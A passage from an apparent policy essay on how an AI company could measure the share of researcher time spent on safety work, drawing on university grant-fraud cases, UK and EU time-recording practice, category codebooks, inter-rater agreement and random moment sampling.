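The whistleblowers had unusually good access to the records. They included a finance director, a dean, a research administrator and the two compliance employees at Texas A&M's foundation. An ordinary researcher may know that one or two reports are wrong, but somebody in finance can see that hundreds are. At an AI company, the people most likely to notice a false figure for the share of time spent on safety are therefore the analysts who compile it. They usually couldn't claim a sixth of a settlement, because no government money is involved.

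Insiders also took a long time to stop the errors, or the government took a long time to act on their reports. The two foundation employees sued in 2013, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas A&M Research Foundation Pays $750,000 to Settle Claims Alleging Improper Charges* dates the improper charges from 2007 to November 2016, more than three years after the suit. Harvard's even split began by 2009 and led to a settlement in 2020. Such delays are tolerable when the remedy is a repayment, but a correction in 2038 would be of little use to a legislator who relied on an AI company's safety share in 2027.

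The size of a payment is a poor guide to how much anyone inflated their time, and the total of all the payments would mostly reflect how prosecutors and universities bargained. In 2020 Harvard repaid only the amount of the loss, while Rice paid double the loss. Yale paid equal amounts in damages and penalties, and the Act allows triple damages. More than half of the settlements also covered matters other than time or didn't specify what they covered.

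The cases can't show how common inflated effort is either. Sixteen settlements in more than two decades is a small number for a system that produces thousands of reports a year at a single university. The table would look the same whether investigators had caught half of about 32 serious cases or one in a hundred of 1,600. Jones Day wrote in 2018 that federal audits of effort were relatively common but that False Claims Act investigations of it were not. Brainard found no sign of a concerted crackdown in 2004, even after three large settlements in 18 months.

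The law also affects who appears in the table. Berger Montague's *$750,000 Settlement Reached in Grant Fraud Lawsuit*, an announcement from the whistleblowers' lawyers, explains that their clients brought no claim against Texas A&M itself because it is a state agency, which the Act doesn't allow whistleblowers to sue. Florida and North Texas are state institutions and still paid, but neither case began with a whistleblower. Similar errors may have gone unreported at other state universities because employees had no reward to expect.

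Every error in the table also favors the institution that made it. A professor who spends 35% of her effort on a grant that pays for 25% certifies a false number too, but no prosecutor will pursue her because the error costs the government nothing. We therefore can't tell from the settlements whether effort reports are too high on average. An AI company that investigated only complaints about its reported share of safety work would have the same problem, since few people would complain that a colleague had reported too little.

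## Deciding what counts as alignment, evaluation or product work

A federal grant has an award number and a stated scope, which is why the government could accuse Rice University of using research grants to pay for unrelated teaching. A professor's Tuesday counts toward her grant if she spends it on the experiments in her proposal, but not if she spends it writing lectures. "Safety" has no award number, and no funder has set its scope. An AI company could record every researcher's hours perfectly and still publish a meaningless figure for the share of time spent on safety, because the figure would depend on which hours the company chose to call safety.

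Researchers don't agree on what makes a topic part of AI safety either, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). The paper proposes counting any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, which many safety researchers treat as marginal because they are mainly worried about catastrophes from future systems.

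*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a narrower definition in a count of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. It defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and put research on harms such as discrimination in a separate ethics category. Safety made up 6.4% of the papers accepted in 2025, and ethics another 6.0%. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would include both, raising safety's share to 12.4%.

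Companies seem to lean toward the narrow definition. Their safety frameworks set out which dangers will make them act. According to Silva, these frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Nvidia's and Cohere's also cover discrimination. The frameworks don't classify hours, but a company writing a rule for that would probably start from its framework. A fairness researcher's hours might then count as safety work at Cohere but not at a competitor.

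### Where the line is hard to draw

A researcher who trains a model to follow instructions is doing alignment work, but she also makes the model easier to sell. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word to mean passing off work as safety research when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves everything else. The paper combines chat models' scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests into a single capability score, then checks how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests follows it.

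Two common tests of how well a model satisfies its users had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so these "alignment" tests measured much the same thing as they did. A company could have raised its alignment scores just by training a bigger model. But avoiding flattery had a correlation of −0.67 with capability, so more capable models tended to flatter users more. Training a model to stop flattering users is therefore unlikely to be capability work labelled as alignment.

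These results come from 2024 models and are about test scores rather than hours of work. Even if bigger models do better on a test, a month of alignment training may still have made one of them safer. But the results do show that a company shouldn't count all instruction-following work as safety without asking what it was for. People who worry about different dangers may also disagree about whether the same hour of work counts as safety. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility that training a model to make fewer factual errors could also strengthen abilities it would need to deceive people.

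A company might try to settle such cases by measuring a project's correlation with capability, but the result depends on the scoring method and the models tested. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a safety fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation was below a set limit. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behavior in records of AI agents' actions. When they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general-knowledge exam. When they scored only how often a model recognized safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 with their first nine models. A company could therefore pick the scoring method or set of models that gave the answer it wanted. Many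 research projects also have no benchmark to correlate.

Dangerous-capability tests are hard to classify because they can be both evaluation and product work. Suppose a researcher checks whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and company policy forbids a launch without the result. If the result could stop the launch, the test counts as both. If the company will launch on a fixed date whatever she finds, the test is closer to product work. Designing a new test that no particular launch requires is evaluation work.

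A misuse filter, which blocks requests for help with things like weapons, reduces harm but isn't alignment in the usual sense, because it stops the model from doing what a user intends. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers whether alignment and misuse prevention could conflict, since a model that reliably obeys people may be less likely to seize control but more useful to a terrorist. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a government could use the same training methods to suppress information. A company therefore can't tell the purpose of the work from the technique, and it should report alignment and misuse prevention separately.

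*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) separates methods that make a model safe through training and design from those that limit the harm if training fails, such as monitoring and adversarial testing. Under this split, research on misuse filters belongs with evaluation rather than alignment. Running the filters is operations work, and so is answering a monitor's alerts, although designing a better monitor is research. The monitoring that adds about 20% to OpenAI's compute use presumably also needs people to look after it. If a company counted time spent answering alerts as safety research, its safety share could rise just because more customers were using the product.

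Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, often has uses its researchers didn't plan. Suppose a researcher looking for signs of deception discovers why the model loses track of long documents. Her hours remain alignment work even if the product team uses the finding a month later, because she was studying deception when she made it. If she then spends two weeks fixing the problem for the product team, those two weeks are product work. The company should still note the spillover, because in Gan's model, committing to a constant safety share in advance has little downside unless safety research also advances capability.

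Security work protects both the public and the company. A stolen model with its safeguards removed could do a lot of damage. The company would also lose one of its most valuable assets, so it would guard the model even if it cared nothing for the public. Most security work is therefore joint work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, which would exclude defending a model against thieves. The company should report security on a separate line so that readers who disagree with the classification can reclassify it.

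The manager of a mixed team has the same problem with nearly every hour. If four of her people do alignment and six do product work, the company could assign 40% of her time to safety, but this is the formula that got Harvard into trouble, and she may have spent most of the month on one late product. The company would get a more accurate figure by counting a meeting about a single project under that project's category, and hiring and performance reviews under general work.

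### Three rules and how to game them

Sorting all these cases by stated purpose, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do, is the most natural method but also the easiest to game, because a company can change "fewer customer complaints" to "reduced risk of harmful outputs" without changing the project. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, where they wanted a definition of capability work for limits on compute that would hold up even if companies reframed their activities to escape it. Recording the purpose before the work begins would help, much as a grant proposal fixes the scope in advance, but staff would soon learn to use safety language in every proposal.

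A company could instead classify work by who uses the result. This is easier to check, because a launch team either received a report or didn't. But managers could inflate the safety share by copying the safety team on every product report, or by moving a product team into the safety department. Classifying work by whose decision it changed would make that harder. It would also leave out early alignment research that hasn't yet changed a decision, and some of that research may be the most valuable safety work the company does.

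The third option is to count only work that the company would do without a commercial need. This comes closest to what critics want to know, which is how much a company does for safety beyond what its business requires. But nobody can observe what the company would have done without that need. The company could also raise its count by dropping its rule that requires tests before a launch, running the same tests anyway and calling them voluntary.

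Asking about commercial need can also give perverse answers. If customers began to insist on safer models, more safety work would have a commercial reason, so the measured safety share would fall even though nobody's work had changed. Work on misuse filters would not count as safety at all, because a company with no customers would have no requests to block.

None of these three rules is good enough alone, but they are useful together. If work counts as safety under all three, the company can classify it as safety with some confidence. If it counts under only one or two, it is probably joint work.

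### One week, six answers

Suppose a researcher works 50 hours in a week and records them accurately. She spends 6 on interpretability, 8 on dangerous-capability testing, 12 on harmlessness training for a product (teaching the model to avoid harmful answers), 14 on debugging that product and 10 in meetings.

The interpretability study is for the alignment team and has no commercial use. The company runs the dangerous-capability tests only because it wants to launch, but the results go to its safety committee. The harmlessness training is meant to reduce harm, but the product team uses the result.

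| Rule | Work counted as safety | Share of all 50 hours | Share of 40 hours, without meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial need | Interpretability (6 hours) | 12% | 15% |
| Used by safety staff | Interpretability and testing (14 hours) | 28% | 35% |
| Stated safety purpose | Interpretability, testing and harmlessness training (26 hours) | 52% | 65% |

The highest figure, 65%, is more than five times the lowest, 12%. The company could cite the highest to announce that its researcher spends most of her time on safety, and a critic could cite the lowest to say that she hardly works on it. A better record of her hours wouldn't settle their disagreement.

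Removing meetings raises all three shares by a quarter. That is harmless if everyone knows about it, but would mislead anyone comparing this company with one that kept them in. It also treats the meetings as if they were split between safety and product in the same proportions as the rest of her week. If all ten hours of meetings were about the product launch, the 12% would be right and the 15% too high.

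### A codebook that people can use

A company needs to settle these questions before it collects any data on hours, and publish the answers in a codebook that defines each category of work and gives rules for breaking ties. Five categories should be enough, because a researcher who has to choose among 30 at the end of the week will probably choose badly.

| Category | What belongs in it | Example |
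|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Changing or explaining a model's behavior to make it safer, with no product depending on the result | Looking for signs of deception inside a model |
| Evaluation | Testing for dangerous behavior or developing safeguards against it, with no launch depending on the result | Designing a new test of help with biological weapons |
| Product | Making models more useful or more capable | Debugging a coding assistant, or training a larger model |
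| Joint | Work that serves two or more of the categories above | A dangerous-capability test required for a launch |
| General | Work that belongs to no particular project | Hiring interviews and company-wide meetings |

Research that makes future models more capable counts as "product" here, even if no customer sees the result for a year. Otherwise a company could put it in a separate "basic research" category and leave it out of the comparison with safety. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI, and a safety codebook should have the same bias. If a researcher can't decide between "alignment" and "product", the hours should go to "product", or to "joint" if the work clearly served both.

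Their proposal also treats activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but not for a codebook for classifying time.

Another approach is to define capability work but not safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies sort their computing jobs into capability work and everything else. This is enough if the aim is to slow AI development. But "everything else" includes serving customers, so a company could cut its capability research in half without adding any safety work.

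The categories must also describe purposes rather than activities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how much time AI researchers spend on activities such as debugging code, designing experiments and attending meetings. Those categories suit a study of how far AI is taking over research, but they don't separate alignment from product work, because debugging an alignment experiment and debugging a shopping assistant would both count as debugging. A company could record both purpose and activity, provided it kept them in separate lists.

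Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers both the AI-led share of research and the division of compute. EconoTimes reports that the company estimates AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in the same July week that safety used 6%. An alignment experiment run by AI agents could count toward both figures, so they may overlap and shouldn't be added together.

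The codebook needs borderline examples as well as definitions, because definitions alone won't settle every case. Silva's instructions for classifying papers included worked examples on subjects such as interpretability and attacks on language models. A company could start with 20 real pieces of work, remove the confidential details, and give the category and the reason for each. It could then add any new case that researchers disagreed about.

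A time entry for work that serves more than one category should name each of them. Hours spent on a test that serves both alignment and evaluation are safety work under either category, so the company can add them to the safety total. It has to list hours separately when a test serves both evaluation and a product launch, even though universities may estimate how to divide such mixed work. Readers can then see how much of the safety share depends on how the company classifies those hours.

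The simplest rule for overhead is to keep general work in the total and publish it as its own share. The researcher's 50-hour week would then appear as 12% alignment, 40% joint, 28% product and 20% general. Readers who prefer to exclude general work can recalculate the other shares from these figures.

The codebook must also specify whose time counts toward the total. Chan and colleagues would exclude people who build software products on top of existing models from a count of AI researchers. That boundary is reasonable, but a company could raise its safety share by moving 50 product engineers outside it, which would reduce the total hours without changing the hours spent on safety.

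A change log should record the date of every change to the codebook, the reason for it, and the old and new figures for the same set of records. If the company moved harmlessness training from the joint category to alignment, for example, the alignment share of the 50-hour week would rise from 12% to 36%. Without the log, readers might think the researcher had tripled her safety work.

### Whether two people would choose the same category

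A codebook is of little use if the category depends on who applies it. The company can test this by having two people separately categorize the same 100 descriptions of work. Neither should know which team did the work, because the team's name would suggest a category.

Counting how often they agree isn't enough, since two people who choose at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

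κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose each person labels 20 of the 100 descriptions as safety and 80 as other work, but only 10 descriptions get the safety label from both. Each person has labeled 10 as safety that the other didn't, so they disagree on 20 and agree on 80. If they had chosen at random in the same proportions, both would have said safety 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would have said other work 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

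Both people would report a safety share of exactly 20%, and their overall agreement would be 80%, but each would classify as safety only half of the work the other did. A company that compared only the totals would think its codebook was working.

Something similar happened in Silva's count. Two language models, which can make errors, classified safety or ethics as either a main goal of each paper or a side note. They agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46 because they classified most papers as having safety or ethics as a main goal, so chance would have produced about 72% agreement. On easier questions, such as whether an abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, kappa was at least 0.70.

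This is a bad sign for classifying work by stated purpose, because a company would have to judge how central safety is to each project. It isn't conclusive, though, since kappa can be low when nearly everything falls into one category. Another measure that is less sensitive to this gave 0.79, and a person who reviewed 34 of the disagreements agreed with the main model in 29. A company should therefore publish the full table of raters' choices as well as kappa.

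The table would also show which definitions need work. If most disagreements concern harmlessness training, the company can add a rule and some examples, then repeat the test on new descriptions, since results on the old ones would mainly reflect people's memory of the answers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) plans a similar study, in which two people would apply a codebook to at least 30 alignment papers and report their agreement. Its pilot used one person and ten papers, so it could reveal confusing definitions but couldn't measure agreement.

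High agreement between coders doesn't make a definition sensible. If the codebook counted all product debugging as safety, two careful people could follow it perfectly and get a kappa of 1, so readers still have to decide whether they accept the definitions. At least one coder should come from outside the company, since colleagues may share assumptions that aren't written in the codebook.

### Splitting joint work or reporting a range

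Some joint work can be separated without a formula. If the launch required only 5 of the researcher's 8 hours of testing, and she spent the other 3 on harder questions for a safety study, those 3 hours count as evaluation work. Her undisputed safety work rises from 6 hours to 9, or 18% of the week, and the remaining 17 joint hours are another 34%.

The company could then report a range, from 18% if none of the joint work counts as safety to 52% if all of it does. Reporting a range is honest, but it can't show whether the researcher met a 25% target, and journalists will probably quote whichever end suits their story.

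Counting half of the joint work as safety gives a single figure, 35%, which is easier to compare from year to year, but the choice of one half is arbitrary. Suppose that 15% of a company's research time is clearly safety work and 20% is joint. Counting half of the joint work gives 25%, while counting a third gives about 22%. A company that chose the fraction after seeing its records could decide whether it had met a 25% target.

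The share of joint work that counts as safety also affects which hours managers will be tempted to relabel. If half of it counts, moving ten percentage points of time from product to joint raises the safety share by five points. If none of it counts, that move adds nothing, but moving ten points from joint to alignment adds ten. Anyone checking the figures should look hardest at the boundary where relabeling would raise the safety share most.

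The range is better for a published figure with no target attached, as long as the company also publishes the joint hours behind it. A binding target needs a single number, and the lower end is the safest choice because it gives the company no credit for work it might have done for the product anyway. If regulators or companies prefer to count a fraction of the joint work, they should set that fraction before time recording begins.

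## Recording time as it is spent: timesheets and random sampling

A codebook lets a company classify researchers' work, but the company still has to find out how they spent their time. Rather than asking them months later, it can collect contemporaneous records, which people make during the work or within about a day of it. It can have every researcher fill in a timesheet, or it can ask researchers at random moments what they are doing and use their answers to estimate how much time goes to each category of work.

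### Timesheets

On a typical timesheet, a researcher enters the hours she worked each day and the project or category she spent them on. At the end of the week she submits the sheet, and her manager approves it or sends it back. If she finds a mistake later, she enters a correction with a date and a reason. The system keeps the old entry so that no one can move hours from product to safety in December without leaving a record.

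All this assumes that she fills in the sheet daily. If she leaves it until Friday, she has to recall four earlier days. If she fills in six weeks in one evening because payroll is chasing her, she is estimating from memory, as she would for an effort report, but with more boxes to fill. She can also copy last week's sheet unchanged, and it will look just as detailed as an honest record.

The accounting firm KPMG studied time recording at UK universities for a group that oversees their costing. KPMG's *Review of time allocation methods* (2012) cites research that favors diaries covering 24 hours at a time, but points out that a university can't make anyone complete a diary at the end of each day. An AI company can't either, but its software can record when a researcher made each entry. The company could then publish the share of hours that researchers entered within a day of working them.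 It could also look for researchers whose entries are identical every week.

Requiring a manager's approval can make timesheets less accurate. KPMG summarizes a 2001 study by Barry Brown, who observed how staff at a large British oil company filled in their timesheets. Where line managers scrutinized the sheets, staff entered what they thought the manager would expect and worried about whether their sheets looked consistent from one period to the next. The study is old and covers one company, and the pressure there may have been unusually strong because the timesheets were used to charge clients. But a researcher whose manager has promised 25% safety work is also under pressure. The manager should confirm only that the sheet is complete, and someone outside the team should check the categories.

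Timesheets don't take much time. If 300 researchers each spend ten minutes a week on them, the total is 650 hours in a 13-week quarter, or about 0.4% of their working time at 40 hours a week.

### Hours, days and lump sums in EU research grants

Under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research program for 2014 to 2020, grant holders calculated staff costs by multiplying the hours people worked on a project by an hourly rate. Its successor, Horizon Europe, uses days and daily rates instead.

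The change has not obviously helped. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, examined 99 research payments for its report on 2024 and found quantifiable errors in 26, many of them in staff costs. It found no significant difference between the two programs. Ufuk Avrupa, Turkey's contact point for EU research funding, says in its summary, *European Court of Auditors has published its annual report* (2025), that staff costs were wrong in 24 of the 99 projects. In 5 of the 34 Horizon Europe projects, the grant holder had kept using the old hourly method or otherwise misapplied the new one, and 3 of those 5 claimed the wrong amount. Others charged estimated costs instead of actual ones, or charged for days when the researcher was absent.

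Several of these errors concerned pay rates, or which of two employers could claim a researcher on loan, so it doesn't follow that a quarter of timesheets are wrong. A company that publishes only a percentage of time would not make errors about pay rates. It could easily make the mistake about absences, but could catch it by comparing timesheets with the leave calendar.

Recording time in whole days would also be too coarse for many AI researchers. If a researcher spends two hours of every eight-hour day on safety and the company records each day under its main activity, her recorded safety share for the year is 0% instead of 25%.

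The European Commission, which runs the programs, increasingly wants to avoid counting time. It can now pay a lump sum for each completed part of a project, whatever the work cost. Experts check the cost estimates before the grant starts and later assess whether the grant holder carried out the work properly. The Commission wants to distribute at least half of Horizon Europe's budget for calls this way by 2027, but according to the European Court of Auditors, about 15% of the grants signed in 2024 used lump sums.

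Lump sums remove most of the paperwork, but like the American universities' 2011 proposal to look at a project's results, they can't show how much time the work took. So an AI company couldn't use them to measure how much of its researchers' time goes to safety. The auditors have also warned that simpler rules for research in the next EU budget could undermine control over spending, according to Euronews' *Simpler rules for next EU budget could weaken spending oversight* (2026).

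### Surveys at UK universities

UK universities have to estimate how academics divide their time, even where no grant pays for it by the hour. Since around 2000 they have used the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC), a shared method for working out what they spend on teaching, research and other activities. Salaries are a large part of that spending, so TRAC requires estimates of staff time.

Universities can collect data on how staff spend their time in three ways. KPMG's *Review of TRAC* (2021) surveyed universities on which method they used and how much time it took.

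| Method | What academics do | Share of universities | Hours per academic per year | Days of administration per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective survey | Report on periods that together cover a year | 44% | 2.2 | 29 |
| Sampled diary | Record a few selected weeks | 17% | 1.4 | 29 |
| Workload plan | Agree a plan, then confirm or revise it at year-end | 29% | 3.5 | 70 |

The retrospective survey relies on academics remembering how they spent their time months earlier. In 2012, universities could ask about four months at once and allow two more months for replies, so academics might have to recall work from more than six months before. KPMG suggested a shorter limit, but academics at the University of St Andrews still report after each four-month period (*Time Allocation Survey (TAS) 2025-2026*, 2025).

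Workload plans come close to the American habit of certifying the budget. At the University of Exeter in 2024, academics received percentages the university had already filled in. They could sign them off or ask for a correction, but TRAC corrections required a change of at least 5% in at least two categories. Suppose a lecturer's research fell eight points short of the plan because teaching and administration each took four points more. Only research would pass the threshold, so the plan would stand. Some universities told KPMG that workload planning had made their data more accurate, and a plan that managers negotiate with staff may well be better than a guess made months later. But it still records intended time, and it usually assumes an average working year, which leaves out the extra hours many academics work.

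The sampled diary takes academics the least effort and is the most useful model for an AI company. The University of Sheffield's *Introducing TAS* requires each person to complete three forms a year, each covering a full week chosen by the university. Academics told KPMG that a random week may not be representative. That is true for an individual, but it matters less for the university's total. The University of Aberdeen's *TAS Guidance* gives the standard answer, which is that the university uses the data only in aggregate and assigns weeks at random. One person's conference week offsets another's week of marking. An AI company would also have to spread the weeks across the year, because if everyone kept a diary in the week before a launch, their errors would not cancel.

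*The Purpose of Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC)*, from the London School of Economics (LSE), explains that the school used to survey all eligible academics and needed 75% of them to reply. It now samples 15%, needs a higher response rate from that sample, and helps them complete the form. For a company with 300 researchers, this would mean surveying 45 people instead of 300. LSE expects to lose more than £1 million a year if research funders decide that its calculation isn't robust enough, so it has a reason to get the figure right that an AI company lacks.

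TRAC's figures are best treated as approximate. Of the universities KPMG surveyed in 2021, 93% thought their time data was at least fair and reasonable, but they were judging their own data. Some staff involved in TRAC believed that the three methods would give different results at the same university. A company could test for such differences cheaply by running two methods side by side for a quarter. Kernohan, who writes about higher education policy, argues that the data only needs to be credible, and that trying to make it more exact than necessary causes much of the burden.

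### Asking at random moments

Random moment sampling shortens the diary to a question about a single minute. If researchers are doing safety work at 20% of randomly chosen working moments, safety takes about 20% of their working time.

US states use random moment time studies to divide the salaries of people who work partly on public assistance programs, such as food aid and Medicaid (the health program for people with low incomes). A school nurse, for example, may spend part of the day on care that Medicaid covers and part on care that it doesn't. *What is a Random Moment Time Study* (2024), from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, describes the method as a substitute for ordinary salary records.

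Under 2 CFR 200.430(g)(5), states, local governments and tribes may substitute random sampling for the usual salary records if the responsible federal agency approves. The provision does not cover universities. The sample must be drawn from all the employees whose salaries will be allocated using the results, and it must cover the whole period to which the results are applied. The results must be statistically valid, but the regulation sets no sample size or margin of error.

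The federal rule on sampling allows some exceptions. A state may divide the salaries of supervisors and support staff according to the sampling results for the people they work with. The federal agency may also accept weaker sampling if little money is at stake or if the state's method costs the federal government less than a compliant one would. An AI company could similarly accept a sampling shortcut if it can only lower the reported share of time spent on safety. But it should sample managers directly instead of dividing their time according to their teams' results.

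HHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Exist in State Agencies' Use of Random Moment Sampling* (2018) describes how the school studies usually run. Each quarter, school districts send a contractor a list of participating staff. The contractor combines the lists, uses the school calendars to work out which minutes are available, and randomly matches people with minutes. Each selected person answers questions about what they were doing at that minute. The contractor assigns each answer a code and calculates the percentage of time in each category.

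An AI company could do nearly the same. Suppose its software picks a researcher and a time, 2:37 on a Tuesday afternoon. At that time she gets a message asking what she is doing and why. She replies that she is testing whether a new model will help plan a cyberattack, because the launch team needs the result by Friday. Someone else uses the codebook to classify her answer as joint work.

The "why" is needed because the same test without the launch would be evaluation work. CMS's *How to answer RMTS* (2024) also tells school staff to explain why they were doing the activity. If somebody else classifies the answers, researchers don't have to agree on what counts as safety, although they can still describe their work in flattering terms. In California, the Orange County Department of Education trains staff to code the answers and to send clarifying questions when a description is too vague.

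Some school programs give people more warning than an AI company should. The Texas program told staff in advance which minute they would have to record, according to *Texas Health and Human Services Commission* (2023), an HHS ruling in a payment dispute. A researcher who knew the minute in advance could arrange to be doing safety work then. Late answers are a smaller problem, because people must rely on memory for only one minute. Macomb ISD, a Michigan school agency, sends reminders up to 48 hours after the moment.

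The company also has to decide which hours to sample. If it sampled only from nine to five, it would miss work done in the evenings before a launch. Suppose it samples from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, which is 98 hours a week, and its researchers work 50 of them. About half the prompts will reach someone who isn't working, and the company leaves those answers out of the total. It therefore needs about twice as many prompts, but it doesn't have to know how many hours anyone works. People who work longer count for more, so the result is safety's share of all hours worked rather than an average of individual percentages. To avoid disturbing people at night, the company could wait until the next morning to ask what they were doing at 9:40 p.m.

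### How many prompts a company needs

The usual formula for the sample size is:

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of answers the company needs, p is the share of time it expects to find, and e is the margin of error it will accept. The 1.96 gives 95% confidence, meaning about 95 of 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin of the true share. The term p(1 − p) measures how much yes-or-no answers vary, which is greatest when half are yes.

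If the true safety share is near 20% and the company wants to be within two percentage points, it needs n = 3.8416 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.02², or 1,537 answers. For 300 researchers, that is about five prompts each per quarter. At 30 seconds a prompt, the researchers would spend about 13 hours in total, compared with 650 hours for timesheets. If two people each spend a minute classifying every answer, that adds 51 hours, which brings the total to about a tenth of the time timesheets take.

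Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many answers, or about 6,150. A company could collect that many over four quarters, so its annual figure would be accurate to about one point. The change between two quarters has a wider margin, nearly three points, because both figures have sampling error. If the figure rose from 20% to 22%, the company shouldn't announce an increase.

The formula doesn't include the number of researchers, so a company with 3,000 of them would also need 1,537 answers, roughly one for every two people.

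But the formula assumes that the company draws each prompt separately from everyone's time. Suppose 60 of the 300 researchers do only safety work and the others do none. If the company picked 30 people to save effort and prompted each of them 51 times, it would collect about 1,530 answers but learn about only 30 people, so the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points instead of two.

The company can get a more accurate estimate by sending more prompts to people whose work varies. CMS lets states combine several groups of staff in one study and divide the sampled moments among them, as long as the total reaches the minimum sample. An AI company could send most of its prompts to researchers who move between safety and product work and fewer to specialists, then weight each group by its share of working time. It should still prompt the specialists occasionally, because otherwise it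 would be assuming that their work matches the organization chart.

### What went wrong in the states

The method is simple, but states have often run it badly. HHS OIG summarized audits of ten states, covering $1.28 billion in school costs from 2003 to 2015, and found that all ten had broken federal requirements in designing their studies. The report counted $435.4 million in improper claims, but most of that sum came from other problems, such as ineligible costs and plans that states hadn't submitted properly. The auditors attributed $57.4 million to faulty sampling, but they could calculate that loss in only five of the ten states. They set aside another $325.1 million in two states because errors in the lists of people or moments made it impossible to tell how much was allowable.

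Several states drew their samples from the wrong people or times. Four had duplicate employees on their lists. In Kansas, 2,441 of 9,000 sampled moments were assigned to care workers whose services the state's Medicaid plan no longer covered. Arizona's contractor assumed a standard work schedule even for employees who didn't follow it. In Mississippi, school employees submitted answers for moments on Thanksgiving and Christmas, when the schools were closed.

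The Mississippi answers are the most worrying for an AI company, because they show that some people will describe their work at a moment when they probably weren't working. The company could check for this by asking about a few moments when it knows the researcher was on leave. If many people report doing alignment work at those moments, it should distrust the other answers too.

New Jersey's contractor threw out most of the sampled moments in its study, and the results changed greatly depending on how many it kept. A company could deliberately skew its results by discarding answers as "unclear" until the safety share looked right, or by drawing several samples and using the most favorable one. Auditors can detect such selection if they have the seed, the number that starts a random number generator, because they can use it to recreate the original list. Six states had not kept their seeds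 or had used software without them. It would be safer for an outsider to draw the list and keep the seed, so that managers couldn't look up the next prompt.

HHS OIG's *New Jersey's Medicaid School-Based Cost Settlement Process* (2022) found that the state's written procedure still didn't meet federal requirements for sampling and that the state had not addressed problems from the earlier audit.

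Five states also assigned wrong codes to answers, and some people in Missouri had described their job in general instead of what they were doing at that moment. An AI researcher's answer of "I work on evaluations" wouldn't tell a coder whether a launch depended on the test. As a safeguard, according to the Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Administrative Code*, a state employee rechecks a random 5% of the answers, which would be 77 of the 1,537.

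Even a clear answer may be impossible to confirm. When HHS OIG looked for medical records to support sampled answers about health services, it found none for about 23% of them in Kansas, 61% in Massachusetts and 94% in Texas. One nurse had written "delivering medication," but the task appeared in neither the nurse's log nor the Medicaid service log. The auditors didn't question these costs, because the staff's completed forms met the federal requirements for payment. A missing log entry doesn't prove that the nurse was doing something else, and federal guidance hadn't told the states to keep such records. AI researchers' computers record more of their work than nurses' paper records do, so a company could check more of its researchers' answers.

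### Unanswered prompts

Unanswered prompts can distort the estimate more than sampling error does. Suppose the company sends 1,537 prompts, 15% go unanswered, and 20% of the 1,306 answers describe safety work. If no one who missed a prompt was doing safety work at the time, the true share is 0.85 × 20%, or 17%. If everyone who missed one was, it is 17% + 15%, or 32%. Sampling error widens this range further.

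Sending more prompts wouldn't narrow this range. With 15,000 prompts and the same response rate, the company would have a very precise estimate for the people who answered but would learn nothing more about the others. To narrow the range, it has to get more people to answer. At a 95% response rate, the range shrinks to between 19% and 24%. UK universities have had to reach 75% in their retrospective surveys, though KPMG could not find out why that level was chosen. At 75%, the range grows to between 15% and 40%.

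The extremes are unlikely, but the people who don't answer probably differ from those who do. A researcher racing to fix a product before launch has more reason to ignore a message than one reading papers about alignment. If only 10% of the missed moments were safety work, the true share would be 18.5%, and the reported 20% would be slightly too high. The company could estimate how many of the missed moments were safety work by choosing some of the missed prompts at random and calling those people the next day to ask what they had been doing.

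According to HHS OIG, CMS's guidance for school programs has a stricter rule, which counts every unanswered prompt as work that Medicaid doesn't cover. Missouri broke this rule by sending extra prompts and leaving out the missing answers. Applied to an AI company, CMS's rule would give a safety share of 17%, and Missouri's method would give 20%. The strict rule is better for a company with a target to meet, because managers would want their teams to answer. It might also encourage researchers to answer carelessly to protect the figure, which is another reason to include moments when they were on leave.

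Schools in Nebraska must reach an 85% participation rate. A district that falls short first gets a warning letter, and the state may later refuse its claims. If a district just meets the requirement and 20% of its answers fall into the category of interest, the true share of its sample in that category could be anywhere from 17% to 32%, depending on what the missing 15% would have answered.

### A company total and little about any one person

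A manager can learn very little about an individual from five prompts a quarter. If a researcher spends 20% of her time on safety, there is a 33% chance that none of her five prompts will arrive while she is working on it, and a 26% chance that at least two will, which would put her estimated share at 40% or more. Even for a team of ten, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. A manager couldn't sensibly use such figures to rank people or cut a team's budget.

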